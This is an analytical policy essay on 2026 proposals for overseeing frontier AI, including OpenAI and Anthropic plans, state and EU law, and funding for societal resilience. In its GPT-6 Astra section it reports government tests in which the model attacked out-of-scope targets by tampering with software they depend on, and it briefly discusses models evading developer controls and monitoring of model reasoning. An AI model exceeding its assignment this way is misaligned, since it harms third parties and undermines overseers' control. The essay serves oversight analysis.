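The November 2025 essay left most of these choices open because OpenAI tied oversight to its two theories of how AI will develop. Under one, AI is an ordinary technology, and governments would promote innovation, protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI, and work with developers against misuse. They would add little new regulation and avoid a patchwork of fifty state laws.

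If superintelligence arrives fast, OpenAI would keep most of these policies. It doubts that typical regulation could add much, so developers would probably also need to work closely with the executive branch and with related agencies in several countries, such as the safety institutes. They would coordinate mainly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Accountability to public institutions would still matter most, though the way to achieve it might differ from the past.

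This gives regulators two approaches to oversight, but there is no test for which one applies. An official can find out whether a model writes working attacks on hospital software, but not whether the world is in the first case or the second. A model may also be ordinary in most respects and dangerous in one. The oversight in the second case is oddly informal, since OpenAI mentions the executive branch but no legislature, court or outside auditor, the usual means of holding an executive to account.

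### The blueprint of June 2026

Seven months later, OpenAI answered some of the open questions in its June blueprint. The first part proposes what the company calls *reverse federalism*, in which states develop laws first and Congress then adopts the parts the states agree on. Federal law would require developers to evaluate severe risks and publish their safety frameworks. An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own framework. The law would also cover incident reports, the security of model weights, whistleblower protection, and penalties. In exchange, Congress would *preempt*, or override, state laws on the same risks. States could still act on subjects such as youth protection, electricity, and education.

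The second part would make CAISI permanent by law, with more money, faster hiring, and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and its response. Separately, CAISI-certified assessors would regularly examine internal use, security and monitoring. They would also track *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

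If CAISI missed its legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models in that time. If four companies each submit a model in the same week, two of the models could be released before CAISI has evaluated them. Developers would have a reason to submit during a busy month, and Congress could weaken the system by cutting CAISI's budget. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed CAISI could delay every model indefinitely. A better compromise might be to let a developer whose evaluation is overdue release the model only to vetted users until CAISI finishes.

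CAISI is far from ready for this work. Khan says most of what the regime needs has yet to be built, much of it by policymakers rather than OpenAI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the best argument for the limited role in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thinks the way to keep testing from turning into a licensing system is to have a civilian agency do it mostly in the open. He also fears that under Executive Order 14409, which makes the testing process classified, companies would end up needing official permission that no law requires.

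Mowshowitz thinks the blueprint could be the start of an acceptable deal but doubts that Congress would get the details right. He thinks fines of a million dollars would not influence such large companies, and even a billion might not, so the government would need the power to force compliance. A federal administration could also enforce the law selectively or not at all, and after preemption no state could step in. He also worries that Congress could weaken the state laws, which are already compromises, and then lose interest. The country would then have given up the states' ability to go further in return for modest transparency.

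### From September to the end of November

OpenAI moved towards supporting stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory, capability-based regulation of the handful of frontier laboratories. He also endorsed four California bills on independent assessors, AI auditors, young people and DNA synthesis, and said the company had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. Governor Newsom later signed two of the four, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

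Critics see a commercial motive. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls the strategy a "regulatory moat" that would use state mandates to build a federal system favouring established companies. OpenAI wants to exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier, so a newcomer would face added costs only once it caught up, and an annual audit costs little compared with training a frontier model. The objection would be stronger if the established companies also wrote the standards.

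The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. That organisation is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government commission supervises it. An AI body that companies could leave whenever they disliked a ruling would lack the compulsory membership that makes the brokers' organisation work.

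The international standards that OpenAI proposed on 21 September (see incident reporting above) would not themselves require licensing or pre-release reviews, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. They are compatible with the call for mandatory national rules, because a country could adopt the standards and add its own penalties.

Other proposals that autumn went further and addressed the speed of development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. In June, Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei, had already proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation. Khan notes that this regime would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests.

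Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If the bill counts only single incidents, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does, a model that helped criminals steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies would fall below the threshold. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The laboratories could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result, but company auditors are paid this way too and still have a reason to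 please their clients.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed broader principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five:

1. Developers would assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
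3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could stop developers from passing them without matching improvements in safety and security.

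If a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, the wait would take up half to three-quarters of the time between models. Researchers could use that time to study the new model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, about 12% of that interval, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment.

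Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. Pachocki had already asked developers to agree on common limits in an essay of 22 November, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported. OpenAI's proposal would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. OpenAI does not specify any threshold, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

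The four most developed proposals give these answers:

| Proposal | Measure of capability | Covers internal use? | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI's tests of the most capable models | Through periodic outside assessments | The developer | Published findings |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The size and likelihood of the harm | Possibly, since "use" can be blocked as well as release | The government, informed by registered evaluators | A block, if catastrophe is imminent |
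| Amodei, November | Thresholds set by an agency | Yes, from the start of training | Regulators | A wait, or a block on training, use or release |
| OpenAI, November | Perplexity and other evaluations | Yes, since the limits apply to development | Left open | No further progress without safeguards |

Agreement is not close. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one. *National Review*'s *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Others think the ideas are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,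 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build such systems first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful developers can make the risks very small.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the chances of legislation. However, President Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto a bill.

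### What binds developers now

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will also require independent audits. None of the three laws sets up government testing before release.

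The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models itself, restricting or withdrawing them, and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two days before these powers took effect, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its safety, security and transparency practices in line with the EU's framework.

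The American federal government relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing and the vulnerability clearinghouse, but an order alone cannot create the licensing power that a statute could. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but said that one company backing away from such commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

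### GPT-6 Astra under each regime

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of these rules because its developer considered it dangerous. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. In the framework's 2025 version, this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

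| Regime | What it asked of Astra | Could anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI itself |
| California | A published framework, a report at release, summaries of internal risks | No |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing until January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction and security, if OpenAI offered Astra in the EU | The European Commission, within the EU |
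| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing binding | Not formally |
| White House accord | Nothing, since companies signed it 26 days after the release began | No |
| June blueprint, had it been law | A CAISI evaluation with published findings | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill, had it been law | Evaluations by a registered evaluator | The government, if it found an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles, had they been law | Assessments from the start of training, embedded evaluators, a wait before Astra helped build its successor | Regulators |

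The Critical rating triggered no additional duty under any of the American laws. California can hold a developer to the framework it publishes to comply with the law, but OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and that a separate Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to regulatory obligations. If OpenAI had ignored its own Critical level, California's ability to act would have depended on which parts of the Preparedness Framework were included in the Frontier Governance Framework.

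In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its stricter controls. Lehane says it also began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. To its credit, OpenAI went well beyond what American law required, but another developer could have released the same model in California without these precautions.

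The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 25 days after the release began. The public had not seen them before then, though OpenAI may have. Under the June blueprint, OpenAI would have had to publish comparable findings from CAISI and explain its response, but it could still have released the model.

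Open-weight models create a further difficulty. Lehane wants rules for the few laboratories at the frontier but does not want those rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". If the rules cover only the most capable models at any given time, they will stop covering models with Astra's abilities once newer models surpass it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capability. At that pace, one could match Astra around March or April 2027, though large jumps may take longer to match. A rule with a fixed threshold would still cover that model but could do little once people had downloaded it, and protection would then depend mainly on how well society had prepared.

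### Oversight as early warning

The strongest argument for treating oversight and resilience as complements is that evaluators can warn defenders about dangerous capabilities before a model is released. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most limits on access to AI, accept testing before release partly for this reason. If CAISI found, a month before release, that a model could take over a common type of pump controller, hundreds of water companies would not have time to replace their controllers, but they could disconnect them from the internet and practise running the pumps by hand.

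This benefit depends on evaluators finishing early enough and on a law ensuring that the results reach people who can use them. California's law requires neither. The June blueprint would make CAISI's findings public, but publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would also help attackers. The September standards proposal came closer, because OpenAI asked for secure channels where governments and critical infrastructure operators could exchange information about vulnerabilities. Amodei's waiting period could also help if developers gave vetted defenders the new model during the wait. The wait limits only the use of a model to build its successor, so it would not by itself delay the model's public release.

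### Resilience in place of restrictions

Resilience can also make some restrictions unnecessary. Suppose a new model would allow attackers to shut down 300 utilities, causing $10 million in damage at each. The expected damage of $3 billion is above the limit in Anthropic's draft bill. If all but 60 of the utilities then disconnect their control systems from the internet, the expected damage falls to $600 million, which is below the limit. The government no longer has this reason to block the model, even though the model is the same.

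A strict capability threshold would not reflect this improvement, since the model scores the same on every test. A rule commensurate with risk would, because it takes society's preparations into account. Lehane writes that obligations should be proportionate to both capabilities and risk. This is sensible, but someone then has to verify that the utilities are protected, and it should not be a developer eager to release its model.

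The same reasoning can become an excuse to avoid binding rules. The most persuasive version of the argument is that laws restrain only the developers who obey them, take years to pass and may be suited to models that are two years old. On this view, money and political effort would do more good in hospitals and utilities, which need protection no matter who built the model. OpenAI's position in 2025 was similar, combining minimal additional regulation with a voluntary resilience ecosystem.

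OpenAI's later proposals weaken the charge that it wanted resilience instead of regulation. The June blueprint calls for resilience in addition to mandatory evaluations and audits, and by September the company was asking Congress to act quickly. Some of the concern remains, because the blueprint still left every release decision to the developer, and the November proposal did not name an enforcer.

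The argument for substitution also depends on the protection already existing. That may be true for a browser that updates itself, but for a hospital whose equipment no longer gets updates, the protection is only planned, and the developer loses little if the plan fails. A restriction should therefore be relaxed only after someone independent has checked the protection that replaces it, and the law should restore the restriction if the protection fails. OpenAI comes closest to this idea in saying that limits can loosen as confidence in safety techniques and human capabilities grow. However, its criteria cover the laboratories and the people overseeing them, not whether water companies can withstand an attack.

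### Who holds the power

In *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht describes a danger of binding rules. States have repeatedly taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence, and he expects them to do the same with frontier AI. Because the risks are real, he doesn't think anyone can or should stop this process entirely. But he worries that state control will leave the most powerful technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or a few political appointees.

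Leicht thinks this begins without any new law. Officials tell a company that they would like to be involved in decisions that affect security, and the company agrees, partly because it worries about its own models and partly because it fears what officials might do otherwise. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to show officials, over several rounds of negotiation, the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Such filters can't secure an open-weight model, so officials who accept this standard have a reason to restrict open weights next. They can then ask about stolen accounts, insecure data centres and copied outputs, and a company that answers honestly will always have to say that some risk remains.

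Government control of frontier AI could also last. Leicht notes that modern states have rarely failed to control a powerful technology, and that encryption was an exception because it was so hard to track. Frontier AI depends on chips and enormous data centres, which are easier to watch, and a government could use the best models to monitor everyone else's. Leicht's argument applies well to frontier models, but less well to capabilities that already run on ordinary hardware.

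He proposes dividing the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. Mowshowitz likewise supports concentrating testing at CAISI, a civilian body, to keep it away from the National Security Agency. Amodei's embedded evaluators would let outsiders observe the companies without relying on the government's goodwill, though a law would have to keep officials from choosing only friendly evaluators. A law passed by Congress would also let courts review a decision to block a model, which is difficult if the decision was an informal request.

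Dividing authority slows the response to an emergency. If three bodies must agree before anyone can stop a dangerous model, the model keeps running while they deliberate. A law could reduce this delay by letting one agency impose a short halt, such as one week, that lapses unless a court or a second agency confirms it.

Secrecy is harder to fix, because the intelligence agencies that know the most about attackers are also the least free to share it. A classified test might show that a model can break into a particular type of water pump, but a town's two technicians would not hear about it because they have no security clearance.

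## Who pays for resilience and how it is measured

Resilience is easy to underfund because whoever pays for it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. A town that learns its water pumps are vulnerable still has to find the money to replace them, and much of the benefit goes to others, such as the local hospital, which gets a safer water supply without paying for it.

### Why nobody buys it alone

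Suppose ten firms use the same open-source program, and a $10 million overhaul of its security would save each of them $3 million in losses from attacks. The overhaul is worth $30 million to the group, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so none does. If all ten split the bill, each would pay $1 million and save $3 million. But each firm would do best if the other nine paid the whole bill.

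Not every firm has to join. Four firms could pay $2.5 million each and still come out ahead, while the other six got the benefit free. Such a deal becomes harder to reach as the same $30 million benefit spreads across more organisations:

| Who benefits | Fewest who could share the $10 million cost and still gain |
|---|---|
| One firm saves $12 million and six others save $3 million each | 1 |
| Ten firms save $3 million each | 4 |
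| 1,000 organisations save $30,000 each | 334 |

Large software companies sometimes fix shared code for their own benefit, as in the first row, but most resilience to AI is closer to the last row. Simons and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's argument that individual organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because the benefits are so widely spread. The OpenAI Foundation uses similar reasoning for some of its medical grants. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) write that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

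Developers also avoid some of the costs they create. A developer earns money by selling access to a new model, while a bank covers the losses from fraud that the model makes easier. The developer therefore has less reason to prevent these losses than if it had to cover them itself.

Firms willing to share the cost still need to know what a measure is worth. If the overhaul would save each of the ten firms only $900,000, the group would lose money by paying for it.

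### Taxes, charges, liability and insurance

Taxes solve the problem of the 334 organisations because nobody can decline to pay. OpenAI argued in its November 2025 essay that governments should promote resilience through industrial policy, which could mean subsidising companies that make protective equipment or committing in advance to buy it. Public money suits protections that everyone shares, such as sewage monitoring. But legislators can cut this funding in a year without incidents, and much of it comes from people who had no part in creating the risk.

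A charge on developers would put more of the cost on the industry. For most of the years since 1990, oil companies in the United States have paid a tax of a few cents a barrel into a fund for cleaning up spills, which can pay even if nobody can identify the polluter. AI developers could pay into a similar fund for shared defences. Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, which relays other outlets' reports, cites an earlier forecast that OpenAI's 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion. A 1% charge on that revenue would raise about $350 million a year. A charge on profits would probably raise nothing, since OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in the same year. A charge on revenue would miss developers that give their models away, though a government could also charge the cloud companies that host those models.

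Liability makes whoever caused a harm compensate the victims. Suppose a $1 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that is liable for it has good reason to take the precaution. Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a developer that can afford to compensate them. A hospital may not be able to prove which model a ransomware gang used, and a small company can't compensate the victims of an epidemic.

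From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so the directive does not help a hospital recover its own losses. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Ordinary damages also do little to discourage near misses. Suppose an AI agent causes $5 million of damage in a failure that had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, more than the developer could pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in such cases to reflect the larger risk, here about $100 million. Developers would then have to take that risk into account, but courts would need to estimate a probability that experts dispute.

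Insurance can make it worthwhile for an organisation to buy protection. If tested backups cost a clinic $20,000 a year and cut its annual premium from $100,000 to $70,000, the clinic saves $10,000 a year. Insurers played this role in electrical safety. However, insurers need most losses to happen independently, and software failures often don't. Gandhi and colleagues recall that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, with losses of more than A$1 billion. A flaw in a popular AI model could affect as many customers at once. Some insurers are already wary. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

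The American nuclear industry offers one model for insuring very large losses. Operators buy private insurance up to a limit, and they all contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion for losses above it. A similar pool for frontier developers would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, though it would leave out developers abroad.

| Way to pay | Who bears the cost | Works best for | Main weakness |
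|---|---|---|---|
| Public budgets | Taxpayers | Protections that everyone shares | Legislators can cut them in quiet years |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Quick starts and unproven ideas | The donor chooses the priorities and can stop |
| Charge on developers | Developers and their customers | Steady funding for shared defences | Misses developers with little revenue or no local business |
| Legal duty | Whoever the law names | Protections that one organisation controls | The weakest organisations may be unable to comply |
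| Liability | Whoever caused the harm | Traceable harm that the developer can afford | Pays only after the harm, if victims can prove their case |
| Insurance | Policyholders | Frequent, independent losses | One failure can produce thousands of claims |

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

Philanthropy can begin before a legislature agrees on anything, and the OpenAI Foundation is potentially its largest source. Its announcements are easy to confuse:

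| Date | Amount | Purpose | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Life sciences and AI resilience together | A pledge with no deadline |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All programmes | A plan for the following year |
| May 2026 | $250 million | Jobs and the economy | For grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own projects |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Grants the Foundation was still finalising |
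| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Data for medical research | A first set of grants |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits | Grants to named recipients |

WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out that the foundation's $25 billion pledge has no deadline. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* covers the $250 million for jobs, which belongs to a separate programme. Only the $130 million that Zaremba announced is specifically for the resilience programme. That is 13% of the $1 billion one-year plan and about 0.5% of the $25 billion pledge.

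The Foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In early December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The Foundation therefore seems to have met its March target early, at least in approvals, but these totals do not show how much went to resilience.

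Less is public about who receives the resilience money. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed no resilience grants, and its latest news about the programme was still Zaremba's June essay. In one large grant that is public, the Foundation gave the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio $17.2 million to expand its monitoring for new pathogens and get results faster. If that grant comes from the $130 million, it is roughly an eighth of the total.

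The Foundation could afford to give much more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that valued the Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Grants of $1 billion a year are about 0.6% of that. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

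However, nearly all of this wealth is OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so the Foundation may have to sell some of them to pay for larger grants. The shares' value can also change quickly. Observer (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, and Denar.mk reports that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after first aiming for $1.4 trillion. That difference lowers the value of a 26% stake by $39 billion, which is more than the Foundation's entire pledge.

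### What other funders spend

Most other known sums are far smaller. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. The next year it announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI. UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund worth more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million. Most of this money goes to alignment rather than adaptation.

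Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists an earlier grant of $570,000 for SecureBio's early-warning project. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is about 30 times as large. A funder of this size can transform a small field, but the field would suffer badly if that funder stopped funding it.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company, offered its own grants in August 2026, totaling $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, to 14 research and pilot projects. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. OpenAI had received more than 400 proposals. One recipient, Yonsei, will use AI to study how well South Korea's legislature oversees the government. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* describes another grant, which will help the Nuclear Threat Initiative build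 an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak, mostly for access to its own products, which is 500 times as much as the cash and credits combined.

### The conflict of interest

The Foundation controls OpenAI, and its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. If it pays for a study that finds chatbots harm teenagers, or for an institute that finds an OpenAI model unsafe, it may reduce the value of its assets. Protecting the public can also protect those assets, because a disaster caused by AI would hurt OpenAI's share price. But an owner of OpenAI shares has a financial reason to prefer protections that let the company keep selling powerful models over research that might justify restricting them. This doesn't show that the Foundation chooses its grants badly, but it gives outsiders good reason to check.

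The company's interest is more direct, because it sells the defensive tools it subsidises. A utility that builds its security around free credits may later have to pay full price or retrain its staff on something else. OpenAI also owns stakes in other companies that develop defensive technology. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a month after it backed another biosecurity start-up, Valthos. OpenAI could therefore profit both from models that add to a risk and from products that reduce it. Even if the products are good, buyers need advice from someone with no financial stake in them.

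SecureBio shows how an organisation can try to protect its independence. The Foundation funds its division that monitors pathogens, while another division tests AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio says it made clear that the grant would not influence what it says about any company's models, and that the Foundation agreed. This public promise is useful, but the division that tests models still belongs to an organisation that may want another grant. Long-term funding that the Foundation could not withdraw after an unwelcome result would make the promise easier to keep.

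A funder can also reduce its conflict of interest by letting someone else choose the recipients. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, where UK AISI runs the selection, and says its money does not influence the choice. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that recipients of its community grants can choose any AI tool or none, which avoids promoting OpenAI's products. OpenAI could do the same with Daybreak by offering small utilities vouchers for any security supplier, or cash to pay a technician. The Foundation could also reduce its own conflict by gradually selling OpenAI shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

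### Whether the public should pay

Critics can say that companies keep the income from AI and leave hospitals, utilities and taxpayers to pay for protection against it. On this view, a subsidised security tool repays only part of that expense.

Defenders of the approach reply that the risks will come from many developers, including foreign ones and those that publish their models' weights, so a country would need working backups even if OpenAI closed tomorrow. They are right, and this makes the protection necessary, but it doesn't justify charging the public for it. Oil spills also come from many companies, and the American fund charges the whole industry. The defenders' practical case is stronger, because a government can't easily collect money from a foreign developer whose model people download for free.

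It would be fair for developers to pay for work that is needed only because of AI, such as testing new models, investigating AI incidents and repairing the flaws that new models reveal. Taxpayers could pay for protections that would be worth having anyway, such as cleaner air, which prevents influenza, and hospital backups, which also help after a fire. Developers that reach a dangerous capability first could pay more, because they determine how soon everyone else has to prepare.

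### Measuring a country's resilience

None of these payers can spend well without knowing which protections work. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, is an early attempt to measure the resilience of a whole country. It uses indicators, which are things researchers can observe and use to represent broader ideas. The indicators cover coping and adaptive capacity (the short-term and longer-term abilities described earlier) and *vulnerability*, the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk.

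The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. These are three of its cyber indicators for Australia:

| Group | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of businesses with at least ten employees that experienced a cyberattack | 30.5%, compared with an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Supply of cybersecurity professionals, estimated from the number of developers on the code-sharing site GitHub | 1.8 million developers, 19th in the world |
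| Adaptive capacity | Share of government bodies that met required security practices | 15% in 2024 |

The last indicator shows how the method works. Gandhi and colleagues could not directly observe how well Australia was reducing its long-term cyber risk, so they looked at whether organisations follow known good practice. They took the figure for government bodies, 15%, from the country's cyber intelligence agency. It looks alarming and suggests an obvious place to improve.

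The severity of this result is harder to judge because the framework has no baseline. The 15% figure could be low for a rich country, or it could reflect an unusually strict requirement. An international index in the same assessment puts Australia in the top tier for cybersecurity. Both results can be true, because a country can have good laws and institutions while most of its agencies fail to follow the rules. The average also doesn't show which agencies fail, and it gives a body that holds millions of health records the same weight as one that holds almost nothing of value.

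Some of the evidence is much weaker. Most developers on GitHub do not work in security. The evidence on hospital training for chemical and biological emergencies comes from six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held such training in the previous year. One entry is a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's emergency plan when comparing it with a NATO standard.

Gandhi and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not combine them into a total score. This caution is sensible because many of the biological indicators come from the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both countries then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. The framework is more useful as a list of gaps to investigate. In Australia, these included the lack of a requirement for companies to screen DNA orders and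 medical stockpiles that might be too small.

### Measuring what a company contributes

In August 2026 Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that offer AI agents. They wanted to measure how a company's decisions affect society's ability to withstand failures of those agents, rather than how well the company protects itself. The paper assesses only Microsoft, as an illustration.

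They used 16 indicators (four for vulnerability, four for coping and eight for adaptation), most of them based on a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley. To find out what companies disclose, they searched documents from 201 companies and read those of the six with the most matches. They then applied 306 search terms to 21 public Microsoft documents and kept 142 relevant passages.

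Microsoft's documents covered tests before release, logs of what agents do, controls on each agent's identity and permissions, and AI tools for cyber defence well. They also promoted increasingly independent "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues count as raising society's exposure. The documents contained little about public incident reports and no commitment to emergency shutdowns or to compensating people harmed by an agent. A model at Microsoft's critical risk level would receive further review, but Microsoft did not rule out deploying it.

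Coverage was strongest where resilience also helped sell products and weakest where a commitment might conflict with commercial interests. The underinvestment argument predicts this, but one company is not enough evidence that the pattern holds across the industry.

The method also gives a company credit for using a term, even if it has not adopted the practice the term refers to. "Risk thresholds" had the most matches, 25, although the documents contained no firm limit. "Error remediation" had 15, but the documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not compensating victims. A company scored on such matches could raise its score by publishing more documents. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what Microsoft discloses, and that Microsoft may have practices its public documents don't mention.

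They suggest having different people classify the same passages to see whether they agree, and checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. The second test could mislead, because a company with good logs may notice and report more incidents than a careless one, and so look worse.

### What better tests would look like

A better test would measure whether protection works, not how much money or how many policies an organisation has. Suppose 400 utilities apply for help with security, and a funder can afford to help 200 for a total of $10 million. If it chooses them by lottery, the other 200 provide a fair comparison. Six months later, an independent team checks how many utilities have fixed their most dangerous flaws:

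| Group | Utilities | Fixed their worst flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Received help | 200 | 120 |
| Did not receive help | 200 | 80 |

Without the comparison, the funder could claim to have protected 120 utilities. But about 80 of them would probably have fixed the flaws anyway, so the programme protected about 40 more, at $250,000 each. If another programme paid a security company to install updates and protected 60 more utilities for $6 million, it would be the better choice, at $100,000 each. OpenAI could run such a trial with Daybreak whenever more organisations apply than it can help.

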